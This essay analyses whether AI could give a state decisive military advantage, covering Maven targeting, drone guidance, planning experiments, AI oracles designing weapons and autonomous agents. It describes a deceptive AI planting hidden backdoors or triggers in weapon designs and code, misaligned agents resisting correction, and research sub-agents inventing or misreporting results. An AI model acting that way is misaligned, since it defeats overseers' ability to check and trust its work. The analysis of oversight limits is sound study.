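Lasting dominance also requires a different kind of reliability from a disarming strike, because it has to survive every year rather than work once. Suppose that each year there is a 1 per cent chance that something ends the advantage, such as a rival catching up, a spy stealing the model, or the AI failing badly at a critical moment. The advantage then has about a 60 per cent chance of lasting fifty years. Raising that to 95 per cent would require cutting the yearly risk to about 0.1 per cent.

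## Narrow tools under human direction

A state that does not trust AI with broad aims can still give it small jobs and check the results. This could be enough for a decisive military advantage if three conditions hold. Military work must divide into bounded tasks, such as spotting a launcher in a photograph or matching a bomb to a target. People must be able to test and supervise a tool for each task. And the combined gains from the tools must be large enough to be decisive. The state would then not need to solve alignment, because it would never leave a system free to pursue a broad aim.

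A former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the American government, argues for bounded tools of this kind in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*. A general model might coordinate the work, but specialised programs should do it. Each program should do only what people ask, and should first pass tests for its one function. The Pentagon would approve a model for particular uses rather than declare it safe for government in general.

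Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, comes closer to promising dominance than that article does. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), he told a congressional subcommittee that the American air campaign against Iran had proved that such tools work, and that the remaining question was how to extend them to more than three million users.

### How Maven divides the work

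Project Maven has grown into the Maven Smart System, a platform Palantir builds for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the system handles a strike. Image-recognition models search satellite pictures and drone video and draw yellow boxes around possible targets. An analyst confirms or rejects each one. The system then proposes nearby aircraft or other weapons and compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. A user picks one, orders the strike from the same screen, and watches the result.

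Much of the benefit comes from putting these steps in one place. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If he is right, software that halved the gathering time would leave about seventeen times as much time for analysis. Building such software depends more on good engineering than on advanced AI.

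Anthropic's Claude was added to the platform later. A source familiar with its military use told CBS News that it is mainly used to sift and summarise intelligence reports and find relevant information faster than an analyst could. The source said people still run the targeting. CSIS says language models let analysts question the system in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

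Very little is public about what Claude contributed in Iran. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, cites press reports for the claim that Claude aided targeting. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* reports that the Pentagon's AI chief credited Grok, a competing model. That is hard to reconcile with a remark by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, that the department had depended on a single AI vendor. Nobody outside the military can yet separate the effects of the language model, the image recognition, and having all the data on one screen.

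Targeting divides quite well into bounded tasks, but deciding what the strikes should achieve does not. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that every American combatant command now uses Maven, but that the war showed the Pentagon needed a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture. What to hit, in what order, and when to stop all depend on the political aim of the war. Developers can test whether a program recognises a radar much more easily than they can test whether it can identify which radars matter to a settlement.

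### Counting the gains over Iran

American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Jones, a lecturer at Newcastle University, told Fortune (2026) that strikes at that speed and volume would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" without AI.

How much AI added depends on what people count. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, compared the opening attack with the "shock and awe" assault on Iraq in 2003. Jake Steckler's Carnegie Endowment study, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), repeats an NGA official's figures for targets processed per day. CSIS quotes an assessment of Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, which compared the staff of a Maven targeting cell with that of its Iraq war counterpart.

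| Measure | Before | With Maven | Gain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of the opening attack | Iraq, 2003 | Iran, 2026: about 1,000 targets in 24 hours | Nearly 2 times | Admiral Cooper, in Bloomberg |
| Targets processed per day | Fewer than 100 | 1,000 with image recognition, 5,000 once Claude was added | More than 50 times | NGA official, in Steckler |
| Staff needed for equal performance | More than 2,000 | About 20 | About 100 times | Exercise assessment, in CSIS |
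| Time to synchronise targeting in the Middle East | Weeks | Hours | Not given | Stanley |

The gains are largest in office work and smallest in the attack itself. If Cooper's "scale" means the number of targets, American forces reached more than half of the 2026 scale in 2003, without Maven but with far more people. CSIS calls the thousand targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. That fits the NGA official's count of targets processed, but not the admiral's comparison with an actual attack.

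The pace also dropped after the first day. Thirteen thousand strikes in 38 days averaged about 340 a day, a third of the opening rate and 7 per cent of the 5,000 targets that Maven can supposedly process. For most of the campaign, something other than finding targets must have limited the number of strikes. It may have been aircraft, munitions or a shortage of targets worth striking, and faster software would not have helped with any of these.

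None of the figures measures the quality of the targets. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* lists more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets, which leaves about 8,000 in other categories. The White House called them all legitimate, while critics blamed reliance on AI for mistaken strikes. Officials have published usage figures instead. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that Maven's peak daily use rose by 4,425 per cent, to about 20 billion tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). The Pentagon declined to give specific examples of what this use produced. Heavy use does show that staff found the system helpful under pressure, since soldiers tend to abandon equipment that gets in their way.

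Steckler judges that the faster strikes have not led to strategic success or fundamentally changed how America fights. He compares them to the hundreds of thousands of sorties over Vietnam, which were a notoriously poor measure of progress. This is one analyst's judgment, made only months after the fighting began. Iran's retaliation, which Stanley's own testimony describes, matters more for decisive advantage. In the early days of the campaign, Iranian drones and missiles struck commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The fastest targeting system in the world did not stop Iran from retaliating, even though Iran has no nuclear weapons and is far weaker than Russia or China.

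### Guidance for the last stretch of a drone's flight

The clearest measured gain from a narrow tool comes from terminal guidance on drones in Ukraine. Most drones there are cheap first-person-view models, which a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. The enemy jams the radio link, often when the drone is close to its target. With terminal guidance, the pilot selects a target while the link still works, and onboard software keeps the drone flying towards it if the link fails.

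According to a March 2025 CSIS report cited by Steckler, AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. One Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, sells guidance modules for $300 each.

Suppose a drone costs $500 and reaches its target 15 per cent of the time. The army would need about 6.7 drones for each one that arrives, at a cost of about $3,300. If guidance software raised the price to $800 and the success rate to 75 per cent, the army would need only 1.3 drones, at a cost of about $1,070. It would save two-thirds of the money and four-fifths of the drones without having to assess the software's values. The argument for controllable tools is strongest in cases like this, where a person picks the target, the software has one job lasting perhaps a few seconds, and soldiers find out immediately if it fails.

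The figures count drones that reach the target. Steckler notes that the strikes are still imprecise, so the share that destroy something is lower. The figures also compare using AI with using nothing, but the realistic alternative is often a fibre-optic cable, which a growing number of Ukrainian drones trail because nobody can jam it. A Ukrainian fibre-optic drone won a recent Pentagon drone competition by more than ten points.

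Every uncrewed system Ukraine uses still needs at least one pilot, and the country trained more than 50,000 pilots in 2025. One analyst cited by Steckler attributes at least 80 per cent of a mission's success to the pilot's skill.

Millions of drones a year have not broken the deadlock either. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that drones seem to have made the front lines more static. Soldiers cannot gather for an assault without a drone seeing them, so the defenders know where to expect it. A tool can therefore work very well in thousands of small engagements without changing the overall course of the war.

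### What the planning experiments tested

The US Air Force's DASH experiments are closer to a controlled test than Iran or Ukraine. In the latest round, the best tool's plans were viable about twice as often as the human ones, but this result makes human planners look much worse than they probably are. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the organisers deliberately took people outside their normal training and put them under stress. Most of them knew air operations, but they also had to protect a drifting Navy ship and investigate a strange electronic signal. They worked without their usual classified networks and data.

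The tools had not seen the scenario before either, and both sides got the same twenty or so pages of briefing. But the company behind the winning tool had cleaned all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. Forces in combat usually do not have time for that preparation. Ohlund said that none of the six tools was ready for operational use.

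He also described plan generation as one of thirteen steps needed to produce an executable plan. If all thirteen took equally long, a tool that did its step instantly would shorten the whole process by less than 8 per cent. This limit applies only to what the Air Force has demonstrated so far, since it hopes to build tools for the other twelve steps.

The previous round showed how hard it is for people to keep up with these tools. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A planner who spent two minutes checking each of the 6,000 would need 200 hours. In practice staff would check only a handful, so 300 options would be hardly more useful than ten. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise,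 Despite Hallucinations* contrasts the service's enthusiastic press release with Major General Robert Claude's more measured account. He insisted that a human must still decide whether a plan is the right thing to do.

The military can learn a good deal by testing a tool on a bounded task, but it is less certain that it will keep doing so. Jordan Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, point out that older military AI did one task and stayed fixed, while generative models do many tasks and change constantly, so a single round of tests before deployment is no longer enough. The Pentagon nonetheless wants each new frontier model in service within 30 days of its release. It also missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. Steckler reports that in May 2025 it cut the staff of its central weapons-testing office by nearly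 74 per cent. A government could reverse these choices, but American practice does not currently match the careful, tool-by-tool approval that would make narrow AI trustworthy.

### People as the slow step

Pilots with a perfectly reliable targeting tool would still have to wait for someone's permission to fire. Steckler, who served as an Army aviation officer, describes pilots waiting five minutes for clearance in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Technology had improved over that period, but the rules had become stricter.

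Suppose that finding a target and choosing a weapon takes 50 minutes and getting approval takes 10. If AI cuts the 50 minutes to one second, the whole process becomes about six times faster. Any significant further speedup requires shortening the approval, because even an instantaneous AI would leave those 10 minutes.

Commanders have room to do that. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which Steckler calls loose by design. Better alignment would remove one reason for the review, the fear that the machine is wrong. Other reasons would remain, because commanders are legally responsible for what their forces do, and somebody has to keep aircraft, artillery and drones out of one another's way. A state that drops the review anyway gives up the supervision that made the tool safe to use, and begins to move from tools towards agents.

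This bottleneck matters most in an ongoing campaign, where new targets keep appearing. A government planning a single large surprise attack could review the whole plan for months beforehand. It would need to make quick decisions only about targets that moved at the last moment, though in an attack on nuclear forces those targets are the most likely to survive.

### Slow to spread, quick to copy

An advantage confined to one headquarters does little for an army of a million people. Steckler sorts the obstacles to wider use into eight groups: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units, and human oversight. One of his examples is the Pentagon's Replicator programme, launched in 2023 to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, which cost roughly $100,000 each,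 while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost under $1,000.

He also gives an example from his own branch. In Iraq in 2006, an Army brigade paired Apache helicopters with drones, and its commander said this raised mission success from 80 per cent to as much as 95. The Army then spent a decade pairing Apaches with the Shadow, an ageing drone that took too long to launch and could not fly in weather the helicopters could handle. Some units left it at home when they deployed. The Army still gave Steckler's squadron an award in 2021, partly for persisting with the pairing, and published papers praising the pairing in 2024, months after announcing its end. This is a reason to be careful with any armed service's account of how well its new system works, including those of Maven and DASH.

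AI software spreads faster than helicopters, but its use is still limited. Stanley said in May 2026 that Maven had more than 50,000 users, under 2 per cent of the three million he hopes for. Sasha Rogelberg reports in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (2026) that fewer than half of the Pentagon's employees use AI at all, and that nobody has established whether the resulting work is any good. DefenseScoop identifies a shortage of computing power as another major bottleneck.

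An all-out war would remove many of these obstacles, as it did in Ukraine, where approval times for uncrewed systems fell from a year or two to as little as two weeks. Steckler expects the political and bureaucratic obstacles to disappear first. The United States would still lack its own supply of batteries, rare earths and cheap chips, and it would have to rewrite its doctrine and retrain its forces while fighting.

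Rivals can use the time to copy. The leader can also copy its rivals. LUCAS, a cheap American attack drone, went from contract to combat in less than a year because its makers reverse-engineered Iran's Shahed. Russian and Ukrainian drones carry the same American Nvidia processors, which Russia gets through the grey market. China has reportedly begun to reorganise its forces around "intelligentized warfare" and AI "command brains", according to a warning by two writers in The Washington Times (2026).

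Maven would be harder to copy than a drone. It took seven years, many data feeds and a staff who know how to use it, and rivals have slow bureaucracies too. Scharre thinks the most important thing in military revolutions is finding the best way to use a technology, rather than getting it first. A country that learned faster than its rivals might therefore stay ahead for years, but its lead would grow gradually, so rivals could see it coming and prepare. They could also weaken a system without matching it. Iran targeted data centres, and China is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt an enemy's data and exploit weaknesses in its algorithms.

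### The balances that narrow tools could tip

Many small gains might add up to something larger across the contests that make up a war. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Zachary Burdette and colleagues at the RAND Corporation (2026) identify four of these contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. Overall, they advise the American military to look for ways of using AI that rely on mass, deception, mission command and cyber resilience.

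Mass is the most striking item on that list for a country that has long preferred a few excellent weapons. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable* describes a RAND scenario in which 950 cheap drones beat a smaller number of better ones, according to a model from the First World War. The best-known model of that period is Lanchester's square law, under which a force's strength equals the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units, so 950 drones are an even match for 475 that are each four times as effective. The law assumes that every drone can attack every enemy drone, which real battlefields rarely allow, but it explains how greater numbers can make up for lower quality.

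Until now, using drones in large numbers has required many pilots. AI would change that if it let one person direct hundreds of drones, but in January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law called the state of swarming "overstated". If AI makes numbers decisive, the country with the best AI may not be the one that benefits. Chinese drones make up over 80 per cent of the world market, according to Steckler, and one manufacturer told reporters that building drones in the United States without Chinese components costs a hundred times as much.

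The contest between hiding and finding bears most directly on decisive advantage, because a disarming strike depends on finding every weapon. Image recognition helps the finder, but RAND's advice to invest in deception suggests that the hider will have good options too, and decoys are cheap. In command, Maven gives everyone from a forward unit to the president the same picture. If the enemy cuts the connection, an army used to that picture may struggle with mission command, which lets junior officers decide how to carry out their orders. Cyber operations could change fastest. Scharre expects the quickest adoption there because software does not have to wait for factories or supply lines.

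On current evidence, narrow tools under human direction give a large advantage. They let 20 people do the targeting work of 2,000 and help several times as many cheap drones reach their targets, which may be enough to defeat an enemy with only conventional forces. But the evidence does not show that they give a decisive advantage. The campaign that used the most AI left a non-nuclear opponent able to strike back, and the front in Ukraine has barely moved.

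A narrow tool could still be decisive. Tracking every missile submarine in an ocean is a bounded task, and a system that did it reliably would need no aims of its own. But it would have to be far better than anything in these examples and arrive before the other side could change how it hides its submarines.

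## Decisive weapons designed by an AI nobody trusts

An AI that worked out how to track every missile submarine could describe the necessary sensor without running the search itself. Naval engineers could then build the sensor, test it and decide whether to use it. This is the strongest case for doing without full alignment, because the AI only supplies designs and people can reject any they don't like. If the invention is good enough, the state gains a decisive advantage without needing to know the AI's aims.

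### An AI that only answers questions

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. An oracle might have its own aims and might lie, but Bostrom points out that its owner could still use it for questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Mathematical proofs are the standard example, because finding one can take genius, while a simple mechanical procedure can check each step.

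If checking every answer is impractical, the owner can check a random sample. If a tenth of the answers are false, a sample of 29 would include at least one false answer about 95 per cent of the time. But sampling only works for answers that somebody could check. As Bostrom notes, a deceptive oracle could answer all the checkable questions truthfully and lie about the rest, and the sample would then contain no false answers.

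A related idea limits the AI to a single task that changes the strategic situation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls such a task a pivotal act. He has in mind stopping everyone else from building a dangerous AI rather than winning a war, but the appeal is similar. Developers would need the AI to behave well during only one job, and nobody could undo the result afterward.

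### Yudkowsky's objection and two replies

Yudkowsky does not think that limiting the AI in this way solves the problem. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that nobody has named a task that is weak enough for the AI to be safe, strong enough to stop everyone else, and impossible without AI. He thinks this is because none exists. He gives destroying all the world's GPUs, the processors that developers use to train AI, as a rough example of the power he means.

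He doesn't think checking the AI's plan helps either. If people could work out all its effects in advance, the AI would know no more than they do about that subject, and they would hardly need it. If the AI does know more, they have to rely on knowledge they don't have.

This argument is strong for plans whose effects spread through the whole world, but weaker for devices. People often establish that something works without knowing why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it relieves pain. When American physicists tested an implosion bomb in July 1945, the explosion would have shown just as convincingly that the design worked if they had got it from an oracle they distrusted.

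Yudkowsky could reply that nobody designed aspirin to deceive the people testing it. Ordinary mistakes are scattered through a design, so a reasonable set of tests will find many of them, but a designer that wants to mislead people can put a fault where they will not look. Any test of a distrusted AI's design is therefore less informative than the same test of an honest human engineer's work.

His other point, that nobody has named a suitable task, is weak evidence about weapons, because a government that thought of such a task would have good reason to keep it secret.

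Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford, questions whether the inventor has to be a single powerful AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes a large collection of AI services, each doing a bounded job with limited time and resources. Some services would develop new ones. A weapons laboratory might use one service to search for materials, another to simulate the finished missile and several more to look for flaws. The collection could far exceed human ability without any part having long-term aims.

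Drexler also argues that people can prevent AI systems from colluding, for example by giving them different training and information and rewarding them for exposing each other's errors. If he is right, a state could use one untrusted AI to check another. Somebody still has to divide up the problem and put the pieces together. Engineers can do this fairly easily for a better missile fin, because they know what the pieces are. It is much harder for a new way of finding submarines, because nobody knows beforehand which pieces it will need. If the state has an AI do the dividing and combining, it is again relying on one system with access to the whole project.

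The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes solving the alignment problem from getting the main benefits of superintelligence. By his definition, people solve the problem only if they build superintelligent agents and can safely get them to use their main beneficial abilities. They could instead avoid the problem by never building such agents and relying on narrow AI or on agents only somewhat better than people. Or they could "handle" it by building superintelligent agents but using them only for a few safe tasks, such as mathematical research, or in very restrictive environments. Using an oracle for weapons design could count as either avoiding the problem or handling it.

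Carlsmith is thinking of benefits like curing diseases, and he accepts that the alternative routes might be slower and more expensive. A cure still works if it arrives three years late, but a weapon that arrives three years after a rival's may be worthless, so caution is a greater disadvantage in a military race. But he also points out that full superintelligence adds less when something other than thinking limits progress. Weapons programmes depend heavily on factories and field trials, so a state whose AI is very good but not superintelligent might not fall far behind.

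### Four inventions and how to check them

How far checking can replace trust depends on what the AI has invented.

Proofs are the easiest case. Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, checks every logical step of a proof. If it accepts a proof with no gaps and no added assumptions, the theorem follows, whoever wrote the proof and whatever their motives. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) presents ten results with such proofs. It runs to 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), but a reader who only wants to know whether the theorems are true can concentrate on their formal statements.

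The formal version of a proof can differ from the version people read, which can hide errors in the latter. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They claimed, correctly, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, but supported this by incorrectly factorising the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, the factorised version gives −1 and the original gives 1. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to turn this argument into Lean, it produced a different, correct proof, which Lean accepted. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

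Something similar happened with OpenAI's announced solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. The paper uses four extra derivatives to bound one quantity, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and so proves less. The solution is probably fine. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But an engineer who used the paper's stronger bound elsewhere would be relying on a step that Lean never checked.

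Some weapons are nearly as easy to check as a mathematical proof. If an AI offers a method for breaking a cipher, its owner can encrypt some new messages and see whether the method recovers them. Willison (2026) mentions that Anthropic used Claude to discover cryptographic weaknesses, at a cost of $100,000 in model use.

A missile seeker, the sensor and software that guide a missile to its target, is harder to check, but engineers can at least test-fire it. After 29 hits in a row, they can be 95 per cent confident that it misses less than a tenth of the time under the test conditions. The tests could still miss an accidental flaw that appears only in conditions the engineers didn't try, such as heavy rain. They could also miss deliberate sabotage, such as a seeker designed to ignore its target whenever it receives a particular 32-bit code in a radar signal. There are about 4.3 billion such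 codes, so a laboratory that tried a million a day would need nearly 12 years to try them all.

Engineers can avoid much of this by taking only the idea from the AI and writing the software themselves. A new way of telling a ship from a decoy might fit on a few pages, which leaves little room to hide a trigger. This takes time, and the engineers have to understand the idea. They can't do this if the AI's contribution is a trained neural network, since nobody can rewrite one from an explanation of how it works.

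A navy can only partly test a method for finding submarines, by trying it on its own boats. Suppose it looks for 14 and finds them all. The navy can then be 95 per cent confident only that the method finds more than about 81 per cent of such submarines. If the rate is 81 per cent and each detection is independent, the chance of finding all of a rival's ten submarines is about 12 per cent. More trials would improve the estimate, but it might not hold for the rival's boats, which have different hulls and crews and patrol other waters.

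The navy can confirm some of the detections by sending a ship or an aircraft to look, but it can't confirm that a patch of sea is empty this way. The most important errors are therefore the hardest to see, because the missed submarines are the ones that would destroy the country's cities. The method might miss submarines below a certain layer of cold water by mistake, or the AI could have designed it to reveal every submarine the navy already knew about and leave out two others. The best available check is to trail some enemy submarines by older methods, keep their positions from the AI and see how many it finds. But submarines that are easy to trail are probably easier for the AI to find as well, so this test would make the method look better than it is.

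Cyberweapon code is the hardest of the four to check. One reviewer reading 200 lines an hour would need about 28 working years to get through ten million lines. A determined government could have a hundred reviewers read it all in three and a half months, but they wouldn't necessarily understand what it does. In 1984, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described how a compiler (the program that turns readable code into machine instructions) could put a back door into other programs without leaving any trace in their source code.

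The owner can test the weapon on a copy of the enemy's network, but the copy will be incomplete, and a trial on the real network might give the operation away. Faulty code might stop working after one enemy software update. If the AI is dishonest, its code could do its job perfectly and also open a route into the owner's own systems. People keep much less control over this weapon than over a sensor, because the AI's code is the weapon itself, which leaves them nothing to build before running it.

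Formal proofs can help with software too. Programmers can prove, for example, that a program never writes to a certain part of memory. But they have to think of each property first, and a hidden function will probably violate one that nobody listed.

For the submarine sensor and the cyberweapon, then, the owner needs the AI to be honest about the weaknesses it knows of, and no test ensures that. This honesty is part of what Barak means by obedience. It falls short of full alignment, but relying on it means trusting the AI, which an oracle was supposed to make unnecessary.

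### What AI-made research was like in 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, it had given an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and no human research group produces results at a similar rate.

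The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the company also revised 14 others. Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

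Those 17 manuscripts make up 2.4 per cent of the total. The true share with errors is probably higher, because people had barely begun to read them. Only about 42 per cent of the main results came with a Lean version. Infobae quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London found that Lean had verified only one of the 30 manuscripts he looked at in his own field, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

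Human researchers make many mistakes too. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI system to look for objective errors in published AI papers and counted 4.7 per paper on average, though the system may have miscounted.

For a weapons laboratory, the work of checking an AI's designs may be a bigger problem than the errors in them. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that one mathematician found one of the manuscripts, on a favourite problem of his, so unintelligible that he would have binned it as a journal editor. The manuscripts were public, so experts anywhere could look for mistakes, whereas a laboratory could show a secret design to only a few people. OpenAI has put itself in a similar position with a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that the company is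 keeping the proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

AI could take over some of the checking. When Bastounis and his co-authors asked GPT-6 Astra about the part of the Navier–Stokes paper that worried them, it found the mismatch with the Lean code in under three and a half minutes. They had told it which lemma to examine, so this doesn't show that it would have found the problem unaided. But it gives some support to Drexler's idea of using AI systems against each other, especially because the checker and the paper came from the same company.

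AI agents did much worse at research when no mechanical check existed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI. Each agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and access to powerful processors. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission, giving one agent's paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

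The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashing servers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. But they tested their best ideas on small or artificial data, dropped them quickly and settled for reporting what had not worked. One agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no such signal could work, a conclusion its reviewer called a "huge leap". AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model failed in much the same ways.

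The researchers found no significant reward hacking. The agents dropped attractive claims when the data did not support them. In five cases, a subordinate agent invented or misreported a result, and the agent in charge caught it each time. So as far as the researchers could see, the problem was poor judgement rather than dishonesty.

The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway superintelligence is near, as they acknowledge. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, and stronger models may already do better. For now, though, a weapons laboratory would probably get excellent engineering from its AI but still have to decide for itself which ideas were worth manufacturing.

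Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, which needs a score, and they can score a proof far more easily than a research programme. An untrusted AI is therefore likely to be best at inventions that people can check, which supports the oracle argument. But a way to find every enemy submarine, which would do most to make an advantage decisive, would be hard to check.

The usefulness of an erratic inventor also depends on how long each check takes. Suppose one in ten of its ideas works. If a check takes a day, the owner can expect a working idea after about ten days. If a check requires a two-year sea trial, and the navy can run only one at a time, the expected wait is twenty years.

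### What a twenty-year lead would buy

Suppose an AI could design, within a year or two, the weapons that human engineers would otherwise produce over the next twenty years. This is a fairly modest assumption about advanced AI, and it suits the oracle argument because human engineers should be able to understand and check designs they would eventually have come up with themselves. The weapons might include large drone swarms, self-aiming rifles, small uncrewed submarines and rockets that deliver cargo across the world in under an hour. Better ways of combining sensor data and passing on orders might matter more than all of these. Some people think such a lead could let even a small group conquer the world.

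If they are right, these designs would escape Yudkowsky's dilemma, because they would be weak enough to check but still strong enough to win. The designs might well be strong enough to defeat an army with today's weapons. But they are for conventional war, and very few of them would help find a rival's last submarine. A nuclear power that saw troop-carrying rockets coming might also mistake them for a nuclear attack and retaliate with its own.

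The lead might not last, either. In 2020, people speculating about the wars of 2040 often imagined swarms of small attack drones. Within five years, Russia and Ukraine were each building attack drones by the million and hanging nets over their supply roads to stop the other side's. Neither side had the new weapon to itself long enough to win with it.

There would also still be the delay that Fearon stresses between an invention and a usable weapon. Brookings' *Forecasting change in military technology, 2020-2040* notes that many defence systems take a couple of decades to develop. If design took five of those twenty years and the AI cut that to zero, the other fifteen would remain. Drones and software would arrive much sooner.

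The less a state trusts its AI, the more it has to check the AI's designs, and checking uses up some of its remaining lead. If a rival's AI is two years behind, a three-year programme of sea trials uses up the whole lead, unless the rival is just as careful. A government in that position would be tempted to cut the trials short. The longest trials would be for inventions like the submarine sensor, where a hidden fault could lead to the loss of a city.

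## Autonomous strategic agents

With a perfect submarine sensor, a navy would know where the enemy's submarines are, but somebody would still have to follow them for months and decide what to do when one entered a neutral port. A state could give this work to sailors with narrow tools, or it could give an autonomous strategic agent the overall goal and let it choose the steps. When an AI serves as a tool or produces designs, people who distrust it can compensate by checking its output, but they would use an agent largely to avoid that checking.

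### What delegation adds

Suppose 200 missile launchers leave their garrisons during a crisis, and an officer needs two minutes to approve a strike on each. Twenty officers working in parallel would need 20 minutes, and by then many launchers would have moved. Agents authorized to approve their own strikes might need only seconds.

Agents would also be easy to copy. An army has to train each drone pilot separately, but a state with one good model can run thousands of copies if it has enough computing power. The copies could share their findings almost instantly, so when a launcher drove out of one copy's area, the copy covering the next area could already be looking for it.

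An agent could keep operating after losing contact with headquarters. Terminal guidance keeps a Ukrainian drone flying towards the target its pilot chose. If that target had gone, an agent could pick another and divide the remaining targets among the drones still flying. This would matter even more underwater, because seawater blocks nearly all radio. Without such an agent, a drone trailing a submarine would have to come up to receive instructions and might lose the submarine.

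A disarming strike on mobile forces would call for all these abilities within about an hour, while nuclear explosions were disrupting communications.

### What delegation demands

The order "Keep the enemy's submarines from threatening us" becomes ambiguous when something unusual happens. A submarine might surface beside a crowded ferry, or a radio message might announce a ceasefire that could be genuine or an enemy trick. The agent would have to work out what its government wanted without being able to ask.

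Testing helps much less with agents than with tools. Developers can test an image recogniser on 100,000 photographs similar to those it will see in use. An agent that makes just 20 choices between two options during a mission has more than a million possible sequences of choices (2²⁰), and real missions involve far more choices. The enemy will also try to create situations that the tests didn't cover. CNAS warns that hidden misalignment may be more likely to surface in war for this reason.

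An agent's aims matter more than a tool's. If an image recogniser has learned to look for the wrong thing, an analyst can reject its suggestions one by one, but an agent with a wrong objective can take many steps towards it. CNAS points out that an unreliable system may correct its own mistakes, while a misaligned one is more likely to resist people's corrections.

An agent needs to share its government's aims only in the situations its mission brings up. If it trails submarines in one sea for a month, how it would govern a conquered country doesn't matter. But broader aims and longer missions make it harder to predict which situations will come up, so an agent with an aim as broad as "win the war" would need something close to full alignment.

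### The pressure to delegate

A state might decide that it can't expect this of any AI and use only tool AIs instead. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that economic and military competition will make that choice hard to sustain.

Part of the argument is that a human overseer slows down a fast trading program, much as approvals delay air strikes. The better the program gets, the more a firm gains by removing the overseer, even if the program is worse than a person in some respects. Something similar happened in chess teams that paired people with computers. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves, and later picked among the computer's suggestions. From about 2007, teams increasingly lost because of the human's mistakes.

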